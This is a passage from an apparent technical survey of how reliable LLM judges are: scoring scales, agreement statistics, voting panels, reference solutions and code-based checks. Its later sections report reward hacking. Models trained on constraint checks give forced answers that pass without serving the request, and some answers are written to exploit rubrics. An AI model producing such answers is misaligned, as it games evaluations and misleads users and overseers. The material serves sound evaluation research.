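Deshpande and colleagues' score for MacGyver answers avoids the main fault of the additive scale because it gives no points for tidy presentation. An answer gets 5 if it is right about solvability and fully feasible, 4 if it has only minor gaps, 3 if it has a clear but fixable flaw, 2 if it wouldn't work as written, and 1 if it is wrong about whether the problem is solvable. The thumbtack answer would probably get 2, or 3 if the judge decides that melted wax could hold the candle in place.

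However, a score of 1 can mean either that the model gave up on a solvable problem or that it proposed a plan for an unsolvable one. The first mistake leaves the user without help, while the second may lead them to try something dangerous. The scale also ranks a useless plan for a solvable problem above an honest but mistaken statement that there is no solution.

The judge in this set-up receives the solvability label along with the problem. This makes its task easier because it doesn't have to work out that a problem is impossible, but the scores therefore don't measure whether it would have noticed this without the label. Any errors in the human labels, which had a kappa of 0.67, also directly affect the scores.

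Deshpande and colleagues report average scores, which are hard to interpret on this scale. After training, their largest model averaged 2.94 for feasibility. That average could come from about 65% of answers scoring 4 (mostly feasible) and the rest scoring 1, or from almost all answers scoring 3, with hardly any mostly feasible.

Training raised the average score slightly, by 0.11 points for the smallest model, 0.03 for the middle one and less than 0.01 for the largest. The largest model's gain is equivalent to about 14 of its 1,683 answers scoring one point higher. Each model answered each problem once, so chance variation in the answers could easily account for a gain that small, even if the judge were perfectly consistent.

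Efficiency scores were much higher than feasibility scores. The largest model scored 4.37 for efficiency after training. The judge rates feasibility and efficiency in separate passes over the same answers, with instructions to ignore efficiency when it rates feasibility. A plan that can't work may therefore score well on efficiency because it is short. Reporting efficiency only for feasible answers would avoid this.

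### What the human checks measured

Padmakumar and colleagues had two computer science doctoral students score 50 MacGyver answers. The two students' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.70, and the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the students' average. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, with 1 as the maximum.

The difference between 0.62 and 0.70 makes the judge look closer to human level than it probably was, because the average of two people is less noisy than either person alone. A third person whose scores had a correlation of 0.70 with those of each student would reach about 0.76 with their average:

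0.70 / √((1 + 0.70) / 2) ≈ 0.76

With only 50 answers, the 95% confidence interval around 0.62 is about 0.41 to 0.77, so the judge may have been almost as good as a third person or much worse. It is also unclear which judge was tested, because the scorer of the 50 answers is described first as GPT-4o-mini and then as GPT-4o, the judge in the main experiments.

A more basic limitation is that the students used the same additive scale as the judge, so the check only measures whether the judge applies the scale as a person would. If both gave the thumbtack answer three points, their agreement would raise the correlation.

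The judge doesn't seem to reject good answers very often. It gave the dataset's reference answers, which people had written or verified, an average quality score of 0.91 out of 1. The smallest model's answers averaged 0.28, but a weak model's answers may fail in obvious ways, so these averages can't establish how often the judge accepts impossible answers. The prompt also gives no instructions for unsolvable problems, so it's unclear how a correct statement that nothing will work could earn the point for a practical solution.

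Nguyen and colleagues checked their judge on 120 pairs of answers from four benchmarks, including MacGyver. Three annotators chose the better answer in each pair. The annotators agreed with each other 79.0% of the time, and the judge agreed with their majority 81.0% of the time. A majority is less noisy than a single person, so a fourth person would match it about 85% of the time if there were only two choices and the annotators erred independently.

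Many of the pairs were probably easy. Each pair had one answer from a debate between models and one that a single model wrote directly or revised by itself, and the judge strongly preferred debate answers in general. On MacGyver problems with the model Qwen3-8B, debate answers won 63.4% of their comparisons with all other methods, while direct answers won 6.1%. The annotators also chose the better answer overall, and someone can prefer a more detailed answer without noticing that one of its steps is impossible. The 81.0% therefore doesn't measure how accurately the judge assesses feasibility.

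Nguyen and colleagues developed a form of debate that produces more varied answers. On MacGyver, it scored 76.4 for quality, against 76.3 for ordinary debate. One of their main conclusions is that the extra variety doesn't reduce quality. For tool-use problems, that conclusion depends on the judge noticing when an unusual use of an object is also impossible. Nguyen and colleagues also describe some cases in which variety made answers less relevant or less consistent with the stated constraints. Their main results give a single quality score for MacGyver and no separate figure for feasibility, so a rise in other scores could hide a fall in feasibility.

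### Unusual uses and borderline cases

Most solvable MacGyver problems (82%) require using objects in unusual ways, so a judge has to distinguish unusual plans from impossible ones. The wording of the question may affect how it does this. In a 2025 critique of creativity measures, judges' verdicts shifted when "unconventional" replaced "conventional" in the question. Those verdicts were about creativity, and feasibility verdicts may not shift in the same way. One test would be to ask a judge whether a plan is possible, with and without a remark that the plan is unconventional.

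STRIVE (2026) provides indirect evidence about borderline cases, because it concerns whether events are plausible rather than whether an answer meets a stated constraint. The judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (kappas of 0.530 and 0.529), but its accuracy was only 57% on cases just past the boundary of plausibility.

A judge can agree with people as closely as people agree with each other and still be unreliable on borderline cases. How much this matters depends on how many cases are borderline. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of clear cases and 57% of borderline ones. If a tenth of the cases are borderline, its overall accuracy is about 91%. If half are borderline, it falls to 76%.

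Tool-use problems may well have a large share of borderline cases, because their writers add constraints until the obvious solutions stop working. Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 revise 200 problems, first by adding a restrictive property and then by adding useless objects. People rated 24.0% of GPT-4's answers to the original problems infeasible, compared with 31.7% after the first change and 35.7% after the second. A judge that looks accurate on simple household advice may therefore do worse on tool-use problems.

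Tian and colleagues released about 4,100 human-rated answers to help others develop automatic evaluation. Many have a label that distinguishes partly wrong answers from mostly wrong ones. Running a judge on these answers would show how often it accepts those that fail at only one or two steps. Correlations and overall preferences can't provide this false-acceptance rate.

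## Experiments on how the judge is set up

The three MacGyver judges had different prompts and scored different answers, so their results can't show which prompt works best. An experiment to test this must keep the answers and reference labels fixed and change only the judging procedure.

### One general judge or five narrow ones

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single general judge with a set of specialised ones. Its benchmark, IneqMath, contains olympiad-level inequality problems. A much easier problem of the same kind is to find the largest C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b. A model can guess the answer, 2, by trying a few numbers, so a correct answer doesn't prove that its reasoning is sound.

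Each narrow judge looks for one kind of fault:

| Judge | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | whether the answer equals the reference, perhaps in another form | accepts √2/2 for 1/√2, rejects 6.28318530718 for 2π |
| Toy case | whether a general conclusion rests on a few particular values | trying two sets of numbers and declaring the smaller result the minimum |
| Logical gap | whether an important step lacks a justification | citing a numerical check without showing any numbers |
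| Numerical approximation | whether rounded values replace exact ones in the argument | dividing by 0.01745 in place of cos 89° |
| Numerical computation | whether the arithmetic is right | working out (1/2)³ as 1/6 |

A solution counts as correct only if it passes all five narrow judges. On 80 human-labelled solutions, the general judge agreed poorly with the labels, while the narrow judges had an average F1 of 0.93. The paper also calls this figure the overall F1, but 0.93 is the average of five separate scores, one of them perfect, and doesn't measure how often the combined verdict is right.

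One judge is also very weak, which the average does not show. The counts below reproduce the published accuracy, precision and recall, assuming "free of this fault" is the positive class.

| Judge | F1 | Faulty solutions accepted | Fault-free solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 1.00 | none | none |
| Toy case | 0.91 | 6 of 42 (14%) | 1 of 38 (3%) |
| Logical gap | 0.96 | 2 of 40 (5%) | 1 of 40 (3%) |
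| Numerical approximation | 0.96 | 2 of 39 (5%) | 1 of 41 (2%) |
| Numerical computation | 0.80 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 1 of 47 (2%) |

The computation judge missed more than two thirds of the solutions with arithmetic errors, which puts its balanced accuracy at about 65%. F1 for one class does not count true rejections, so a judge that accepted every solution would still have scored 0.75. When Sheng and colleagues tried o3-mini as the computation judge, it had 100% recall, 58.2% accuracy, 58.2% precision and an F1 of 0.74, which is consistent with accepting every solution.

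The comparison with the general judge doesn't isolate the effect of narrow questions, because the five judges run on four different models. The researchers also chose between models using the same 80 solutions, which makes the final scores somewhat optimistic. The choice of model made a large difference, with F1 for the logical gap judge ranging from 0.50 with GPT-4o mini to 0.96 with o4-mini.

Dividing the checks among judges can also leave faults that no judge catches. The prompt for the logical gap judge tells it to ignore toy cases, because another judge handles them. In one solution, a model set all three variables equal, found the minimum by calculus and presented the result as a general proof. The toy case judge accepted it because the calculus was correct. On another problem, the logical gap judge also accepted a solution that fixed two of the three variables at 1 "without loss of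 generality" without justification.

The score of xAI's Grok 3 mini fell from 71.5% when only final answers were judged to 6.0% when all five judges were used. False rejections can't explain much of this fall, because a faultless solution would pass all four reasoning judges about 91% of the time, given the rates in the table and assuming the judges' errors are independent.

### Several criteria in one call

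Narrow questions take more compute because the judge has to read the answer again for each one. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy a judge loses when it answers several questions in one call. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 human-labelled verdicts on research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), and logs of coding agents, which average 49,400.

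The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, compared with judging one criterion per call. It includes three of the six judges tested.

| Judge | Reports, 2 criteria | Reports, 4 criteria | Coding logs, 2 criteria | Coding logs, 3 criteria | Coding logs, 5 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −1.7 | −1.1 | −20.0 | −25.6 | −19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.6 | −1.9 | −8.9 | −27.8 | −31.6 |
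| GLM-5.1 | +0.3 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −19.3 | −35.4 |

Batching several criteria into one call did little harm on the reports but a lot on the coding logs, where every judge lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the way evidence in a coding log is scattered across tool calls, edits, failed attempts and repairs. RubricEval also found that judges did worse with whole checklists than with single criteria.

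The exact losses are very uncertain. The experiment used a fifth of the benchmark, or about 169 verdicts on coding logs. If violations were as common there as in the full set, about 29 of the 169 were violations, and perhaps three of those concerned planning. The score averages balanced accuracy over four categories, so missing one planning violation would lower it by about four points (1/3 × 1/2 × 1/4). GLM-5.1 scored 80.8% on the full benchmark, and a loss of 35 points would put it below random guessing. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy because it was the same for every judge.

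Checking five criteria in separate calls on such logs requires the judge to read about 247,000 tokens, compared with 49,400 for a single call. For short reports, batching the criteria into one call may be a reasonable way to save tokens.

Peng and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt telling the judge to be either strict or flexible. On coding logs, the strict wording raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-oss 120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. They conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt, but Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, changed more than GPT-oss 120B did. Another possible explanation is that strict instructions help judges that are too lenient and hurt those that are already strict enough.

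### Asking the same judge again

A judge with random sampling may give different verdicts on the same input, and a majority vote over several runs removes some of this noise. If each run is right with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of k runs (with k odd) is right with probability:

P(majority right) = Σ C(k, j) p<sup>j</sup> (1 − p)<sup>k−j</sup>, summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k

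C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of k. Voting helps when p is above one half and does harm when it is below:

| Chance that one run is right | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 9 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 16% | 10% |

RuVerBench measured much smaller gains than those in the first row. On coding logs, three votes raised balanced accuracy by 0.4 to 3.3 points, depending on the judge. Most of the benefit came within three to five votes. On research reports, the gain was never more than 1.2 points with up to nine votes.

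Voting made GPT-oss 120B worse on coding logs, where a majority of nine votes scored 3.6 points below a single vote. Peng and colleagues traced this to the 19.8% of criteria that the judge got wrong in most of nine runs. On these criteria, a single run was right 10.5% of the time and a majority of five 4.4%. A majority of nine was right 0% of the time, but only because the same nine runs were used to select the criteria. The 10.5% is more informative because it means the judge was wrong in roughly eight runs out of nine, so asking it again could hardly help.

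Asking another model may help more. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap in errors was 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding logs. If two judges each misjudged 10% of criteria, and both were wrong on a fifth of the criteria that at least one misjudged, they would both be wrong on 3.3% of all criteria. Independent errors would make that 1%, but the second judge would still be right on two thirds of the first one's mistakes. The voting experiment used one model at a time, so it doesn't measure how much a panel of different models would gain.

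### How many judges it takes to reject

Majority voting works poorly for a mixed panel when all its members are lenient. In the study described earlier, Jain and colleagues had 14 models judge feedback on pupils' programs. They propose a minority veto, which rejects an answer if even a few judges vote against it.

To calculate the effect for a small panel, suppose that five judges each accept 96% of good answers and catch 25% of bad ones, and that their errors are independent.

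| Rule | Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 4% | 75% |
| Five judges, one vote rejects | 18.5% | 23.7% |
| Five judges, two votes reject | 1.5% | 63.3% |
| Five judges, three votes reject (majority) | 0.1% | 89.6% |

Under majority rule, the panel accepts more bad answers than a single judge does. Each member catches only a quarter of bad answers, so three of them rarely catch the same one. Requiring fewer votes to reject an answer reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

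On the real feedback, Jain and colleagues got the best results when four votes from the 14 judges were enough to reject. The panel then accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback and caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% under majority rule. With 14 independent judges with the rates above, the same rule would reject only 0.2% of good answers and catch 48% of bad ones. The real judges' error rates varied, but much of the shortfall probably comes from shared errors. Between 26% and 29% of the invalid feedback was missed by all 14 judges (the paper gives both figures), so no threshold could have caught it. Letting a single judge reject would have caught the rest, but it would also have rejected up to 42% of the valid feedback.

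The veto's main reported success is an error of at most 2.8 percentage points, but this concerns the estimated share of valid feedback from each model. An estimate of that kind can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong. Suppose that 1,000 pieces of feedback include 75 invalid ones, the proportion in the study:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Valid (925) | 883 | 42 |
| Invalid (75) | 52 | 23 |

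The panel accepts 935 pieces, so it estimates that 93.5% are valid, one percentage point above the true figure of 92.5%. The error is small because the 42 false rejections nearly cancel the 52 false acceptances. Someone who relied on the individual verdicts would still accept 52 of the 75 invalid pieces, and nearly two thirds of the pieces they rejected would be valid.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they also needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold. Different judges or a different task would probably need another threshold, and therefore new labels.

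### Reference solutions, correct and false

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving a judge the correct solution makes its task easier. It used 1,151 questions from school exams and university textbooks, with answers that GPT-3.5 had written for an earlier study. Three people marked each answer, and all three gave the same mark 76.7% of the time. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, then marked the same answers without a solution, with the official one, or with a false one.

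The models marked more accurately with official solutions than with no solution, and their ranking of the answers was closer to the human ranking. False solutions made the marks less accurate but left the ranking intact. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the models follow the reference they receive. A judge that worked out the physics itself would have detected the error in the reference.

A judge can rank answers correctly and still get yes-or-no decisions wrong. Suppose that three answers deserve 3, 2 and 1 marks, the pass mark is 2, and a false solution leads the judge to take one mark off each answer. The scores become 2, 1 and 0, so the order is unchanged, but the second answer fails when it should pass. The same could happen with a constraint. If the notes for the dinner request wrongly list baked cheesecake as a dessert that needs no oven, a judge that relies on them will accept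 the menu.

This matters most when a model writes the reference. In the 2023 test described at the start, GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong maths answers when it could compare them with its own solution. It could already solve those problems, but on harder ones it would be more likely to write a wrong reference.

References helped much less with essays. Yeadon and colleagues had the models mark 55 scripts of five short physics essays each. Marking guidance didn't bring the models' ranking closer to the human one. Sample essays with their marks moved the models' average close to the human average, but their ranking still had almost no relation to the human one. The models seem to have learned what marks to expect, but not which essays deserved them. Some of the mismatch may come from the human marks, since Yeadon and colleagues warn that unreliable human marking limits what such comparisons can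 show.

### Letting code do the arithmetic

A judge can also hand part of its work to a program. The numerical computation judge in IneqMath works this way. It has three steps:

1. The model finds the equations in the solution that contain only numbers.
2. It translates each equation into a short Python program.
3. Python calculates both sides and tests whether they match.

The third step is exact except for the tolerance. The prompt suggests accepting differences below 0.01, so a solution that gives 0.035 for a true value of 0.030 could pass. The first two steps depend on the model, and an error in either can make the calculation useless.

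One published failure comes from the first step, in which the model extracts equations from the solution. The solution adds 0.4, 0.0294 and 1.6 and gets 3.1294 instead of 2.0294. The model missed this equation and extracted a correct one from elsewhere in the solution. Python confirmed that equation, and the judge accepted the solution.

The second step goes wrong in an example that Sheng and colleagues use to illustrate how the judge works. The solution contains the equation 3 + 27/27 + 2/3 = 4, but the left side equals 4⅔. The Python program leaves out the last term, so it checks the wrong equation, 3 + 27/27 = 4, which is true. The missing term may be a slip in the paper rather than part of the judge's output.

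### From a sentence to a formal constraint

The same risk applies to logical constraints. The dinner request says that any course with meat needs a meat-free version. To check this with a program, someone first has to turn the rule into a formula:

for every course k: if some version of k contains meat, then some version of k contains no meat

The menu also needs to be translated into a list of facts: the soup has one version, the stew has a beef version and a bean version, and only the beef version contains meat. The program checks each course and finds that the rule holds for all of them.

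Now suppose that a model translates the rule slightly differently:

if some dish on the menu contains meat, then some dish on the menu contains no meat

Both formulas are reasonable readings of a hurried sentence, and both accept this menu. They differ if the cook makes the soup with beef stock:

| Menu | Rule for each course | Rule for the whole menu |
|---|---|---|
| soup with vegetable stock, beef and bean stews | satisfied | satisfied |
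| soup with beef stock, beef and bean stews | violated | satisfied |

The second formula accepts the menu because the bean stew is meat-free, even though the soup is not, so a vegetarian guest gets no first course. The program applied the formula correctly, so running it again or using another program would give the same result. The model can also get a fact wrong. If it records the soup as meat-free because of its name, even the correct formula will accept the menu.

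A mistranslation can also cause a false rejection. The cook has two gas rings for three pots. A solver, which is a program that searches for values that meet a set of conditions, can check whether any timetable works by looking for a ring and a starting time for each pot. If the beef stew takes two hours, the bean stew one hour and the soup half an hour, the solver will find a timetable that keeps the beef stew on one ring while the other two dishes take turns on the second. But if the model writes that every pot needs its own ring for the whole evening, the solver will correctly report that no timetable exists, and someone who sees only the result would take this as proof that the dinner is impossible.

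Answers written to satisfy or break the constraint can expose such errors. The menu with vegetable stock doesn't distinguish the two formulas, but the one with beef stock does. Test cases near the boundary of the rule help because even a badly translated rule will often get the obvious cases right. A translated rule stays the same for every answer, so a person can review it once. The facts change with each answer, so they need checking for every answer, or at least for a sample.

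### Code, solver, judge or person

Code is the best way to check the budget in the dinner request once someone has read the prices from the list. A model can read them, as long as the program also prints the items it added up, so that a missing price is easy to spot. A solver is worth the effort when the question is whether any arrangement works, as with the gas rings, and when the same formal rule can be used to check many answers.

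A language model is the natural choice for constraints that depend on reading and general knowledge, such as whether a dessert needs an oven. For long outputs, each call should check only one criterion. Taking three votes is a cheap improvement when repeated runs disagree. Runs that agree can still be wrong, and in that case adding a second model is a better use of money than taking more votes from the first. A reference solution is useful if someone has verified it.

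Labelling by people is expensive. Peng and colleagues estimate that labelling RuVerBench took about 500 hours and would cost $24,500 at American rates, or about $10 per verdict. Each verdict required two independent labels and a further check if they differed. People also make mistakes on long logs. On the coding logs, one of the two groups of annotators reached a balanced accuracy of only 86.2% against the final labels, while GPT-5.4 reached 89.4%.

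A person has to stay involved in marking exams, however accurate the judge is. Yeadon and colleagues note that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, doesn't allow AI to be the only means of awarding marks. Elsewhere, people can save time by reviewing only the answers that a panel rejects, but this corrects only wrong rejections. In the example with 1,000 pieces of feedback, they would read the 65 rejected pieces and accept the 42 good ones, but they would miss the 52 bad pieces that the panel accepted.

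## Forced answers that meet the constraint but fail the request

The model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an explanation, as requested, that scored 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When the same request also required exactly five numbers in the reply, the model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the constraint check but scored 2.00 for quality.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports this forced answer from tests of leading models on IFBench. Like the older IFEval, IFBench adds constraints to ordinary requests and uses code to check only the constraints. Each model answered with and without the constraint. Three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then scored how well each answer served the request, and the researchers averaged the scores.

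All the models did well on the plain requests. Adding the constraint lowered their quality scores, and the largest falls were among the models that satisfied the most constraints. Someone choosing a model by its IFBench score could therefore pick one of the worst at answering the requests. DeepSeek could have given a full explanation containing exactly five numbers and still passed.

### What the LLM judges noticed

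Code checked the constraint here, and its verdict was correct. The LLM judges were asked about quality and gave the reply a low score. The result shows that checking only the constraint can miss a poor reply. It doesn't show that LLM judges prefer forced answers.

Replacing the code with an LLM wouldn't help if the LLM still checked only whether the answer meets the constraints. Even a perfect constraint judge would accept the five numbers, or an apple each for dinner. *VerIF* (2025), a training method, uses code to check length, format and keywords, and an LLM to check everything else, such as style. Both check only whether the answer satisfies the constraints, so a forced answer can pass both.

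Yoon and colleagues do not report having people check the quality scores. The criteria in their scoring prompt include depth and creativity, so a constraint that limits length or vocabulary may lower the score of even the best possible answer. The criteria also include how well the answer meets its constraints, although the researchers describe the score as measuring only how well it serves the request. A half-point drop would therefore be hard to interpret, but a drop from 9.33 to 2.00 is not, since the five numbers are there to read.

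### Training on the constraint check

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write answers that get a high score, called a reward. When the reward depends only on whether an answer meets the constraint, a forced answer gets the same reward as a good one.

The open OLMo 3 models allow a first look at the effect because their developers released versions from before and after this kind of training. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared, the later version satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. The training also covered other tasks, so the comparison doesn't show which part of it caused the change.

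The researchers then trained models themselves, using 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. The models were Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without reasoning, and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The reward was the share of constraints that passed the code's checks. The table gives average IFBench results for the five set-ups, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the only quality judge. CALIF is the researchers' proposed remedy.

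| | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 4.5 |
| Trained on the constraint check | 44.9% | 3.0 |
| Trained with CALIF | 34.6% | 4.6 |

One request was for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. Before training, the model defined all four but left out the markers. After training on the constraint check, it wrote the markers and the four names without any definitions. The model trained with CALIF wrote both the markers and the definitions.

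Training also lowered the quality of answers that had already passed. Another request was to explain what a piece of Python code does without using any word more than five times. The original model's explanation met this limit and scored 7. The trained model replied with one word, "config", which also met the limit but scored 1. Across the five set-ups, quality fell by 2.05 points where an answer went from failing to passing, and by 1.26 points where it passed both before and after training.

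A very short answer safely meets many constraints because it has few chances to break them. The average answer from the smallest model without reasoning fell from 485 tokens to 152. Token counts don't depend on an LLM judge's opinion, but a shorter answer isn't always worse.

### The missing term

Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. Let x be the request, c the constraint and y the answer. The probability of an answer given both the request and the constraint is:

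p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so the best answer is the one that maximises:

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The constraint term, log p(c | y, x), measures how well the answer fits the constraint. The request term, log p(y | x), measures how likely the answer is given the request alone. A constraint check evaluates only the constraint term.

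In the dinner example, an apple for each person satisfies every constraint, and so does the menu of soup, two stews and fresh fruit. Their constraint terms are equal (log 1 = 0), so only the request term can separate them. Someone who was asked only to suggest a dinner for six would hardly ever suggest an apple each, so that answer has a much lower request term.

The argument treats a likely answer as a good one, which is reasonable only if the model already answers plain requests well. Longer texts also tend to be less likely, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose "config" is a single token with a log-probability of −10, while a 60-token explanation averages −1.5 per token. The explanation's total is −90, so the formula, taken literally, ranks "config" higher. The researchers avoid this by using the average per token, which ranks the explanation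 higher.

### How CALIF sets its bounds

Rewarding this average directly creates another way to cheat. Repeated phrases are easy to predict, so a model can raise the average by repeating itself. CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following) instead gives a small bonus to answers whose average falls between two bounds. Before the training starts, the original model writes two answers to each request:

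- The lower bound comes from its answer to the request with the constraint.
- The upper bound comes from its answer to the request alone.

The original model computes both averages as if it had seen only the request. With v for the share of constraints met, ℓ for the new answer's average log-likelihood, and ℓ<sub>0</sub> and ℓ<sub>1</sub> for the lower and upper bounds, the reward is:

- v, if ℓ is below ℓ<sub>0</sub>
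- v + 0.1, if ℓ is between ℓ<sub>0</sub> and ℓ<sub>1</sub> and v is above 0
- 0, if ℓ is above ℓ<sub>1</sub>

If the lower bound turns out higher than the upper one, no answer can earn the bonus, but those above ℓ<sub>1</sub> still get 0.

Suppose code could check all three dinner constraints and the bounds were −1.5 and −0.8. With invented likelihoods, the rewards might be:

| Answer | Constraints met | ℓ | Reward |
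|---|---|---|---|
| soup, two stews, fresh fruit | 3 of 3 | −1.1 | 1.10 |
| an apple each | 3 of 3 | −5.0 | 1.00 |
| soup, two stews, baked cheesecake | 2 of 3 | −1.0 | 0.77 |
| a permitted menu repeated many times | 3 of 3 | −0.4 | 0 |

CALIF ranks the proper dinner above the apples, but the apples still get the full reward for meeting the constraints and rank above the otherwise good menu with the cheesecake. If all of a model's attempts are either forced or slightly faulty, training with CALIF can favour the forced ones.

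Yoon and colleagues tested the parts of the method on Qwen3 1.7B without reasoning:

| Training reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average log-likelihood | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| constraint check only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| check plus likelihood, without bounds | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
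| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Without the lower bound, the model wrote very short answers, as it did when trained on the check alone. Without the upper bound, answers grew longer and quality fell. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, a common alternative, brought quality back to 3.98 but left constraint satisfaction at 23.0%, barely above the starting point.

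Averaged over all five set-ups, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction by 7.7 percentage points, far less than the 18.0 from training on the constraint check alone. Some of that difference would have come from worthless forced answers, but separate averages for satisfaction and quality can't show how much. On three further benchmarks, whose rubrics cover quality as well as constraints, CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the check alone did so in 14.

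### Repeating the constraint in the answer

A model can also force an answer by restating the constraint. If asked for a story with a happy ending, the model can add the sentence "this story has a happy ending" to a story that doesn't have one. A judge may wrongly accept such a story, as with the meal plans that announced a calorie total they didn't meet.

Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *UNSPECIFIC*, look for such superficial compliance in news articles, stories and blog posts. Each request has 39 constraints, which a model derived from existing texts. Some constraints state exactly what to write. For example, one names the Alaska Association of Student Government as the organiser of a protest, so an answer can satisfy it by repeating the name. They found that constraints shared by two similar articles were more general and led to less copying.

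In one study, a model cut each answer from about 500 words to a quarter of that length to test how deeply the answer met its constraints. LLM judges then checked the constraints again on the summary. The summary should still meet a constraint that shaped the whole article, but it will probably drop a sentence added just to satisfy one. Of the constraints satisfied in the full texts, 28.4% were still satisfied in the news summaries and 63.1% in the blog summaries.

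The test can change which model scores higher. On news constraints drawn from a single article, Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 89.6% of the constraints in the full text, compared with 79.0% for GPT-5 Mini. In the summaries, Claude satisfied 15.9% and GPT-5 Mini satisfied 30.6%.

But much of the decline may come from the summaries' length, since a 125-word summary has about three words for each constraint. So Sharma and colleagues also had two models write 125-word articles directly. The table shows the share of constraints satisfied, again for news constraints from a single article.

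| Model | Full article | Summary | Article written at 125 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 78.8% | 29.3% | 37.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.2% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Of the 50 percentage points GPT-5 Mini lost in summaries, 42 were also lost when it wrote a short article from the start. For Llama, this was true of only 10 of the 25 points. For blogs, summaries scored almost the same as short articles with both models. A constraint missing from a summary was therefore not necessarily satisfied only superficially. Some constraints also concern details that a good summary leaves out, such as the name of a protest's organiser, which an article can properly include in one sentence.

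The judges disagreed about the summaries too. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano both found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's full news articles satisfied about 90% of the single-article constraints. For the summaries, Haiku's figure was 24.2% and Nano's was 7.5%. People in this study rated how natural the constraints were, not whether the answers satisfied them, so there are no human labels to show which judge was more accurate.

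### Requests with no honest answer

Sometimes only a forced answer does everything the user asked. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) collects 169 tasks in which the user asks for a conclusion that the supplied documents can't support. An honest answer has to say that the evidence is missing or contradictory. These tasks are impossible for a different reason than MacGyver's unsolvable problems, where the available objects can't do the job.

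One task asks for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The answer must be a single percentage to one decimal place, contain no hedging, and stay faithful to the documents. But the documents report no trials on preventing infection and give no such probability.

The researchers had Anthropic's Sonnet write a scoring rubric for the task. The rubric gave 15 points for a single percentage, 15 for avoiding hedging, and 20 for stating 0.0% on prevention, on the grounds that no trials existed. But a lack of trials doesn't mean the drug has no effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest explanation that the documents don't support any percentage scored 36. The judge applied the rubric as written, so a more careful judge with the same rubric might well have given the same scores.

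Qin and colleagues tested rubrics from eleven models by having Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and write an answer designed to score well. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored this answer and an honest one. Opus 5 then checked the designed answer against a certificate, a list of what an honest answer to the task may and may not claim. A rubric failed if the designed answer broke the certificate and scored at least as high as the honest one. Rubrics failed on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which model wrote them.

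On 45 of the hardest tasks, rubrics derived from the certificates never failed. This suggests that better rubrics are possible, but the same certificates also determined which answers counted as dishonest, so the comparison isn't independent.

The failure rates also depend heavily on which model checks the certificates. On one set of 45 rubrics, with the same answers and scores, the rate was 33% with Opus 5 as checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the paper's authors labelled 40 answers and agreed with Opus on 38, which is reassuring but comes from a single rater.

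Generated rubrics did much better when nobody tried to exploit them. A model wrote five answers to each of 18 of the hard tasks without seeing the rubric. In five tasks, none of its answers was honest. In the other 13, the answer that scored highest under the generated rubric was always honest. Across all 18 tasks, the top-scoring answer was dishonest 28% of the time, compared with 44% for an answer picked at random. The researchers didn't train a model on these rubrics, so the study doesn't show whether a trained model would learn to exploit them.

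A rubric for such tasks must give credit for correctly saying that a request can't be met. If the dinner budget were £2, the most useful reply would be that this won't feed six people. But the rubric must give this credit only when the task is impossible, or a model could earn it by refusing everything. On 48 answerable tasks, the correct answer always ranked above a needless refusal under the generated rubrics. This was an easy test, since a rubric that only rewarded decisive answers also passed it.

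### Why a product works better than a sum

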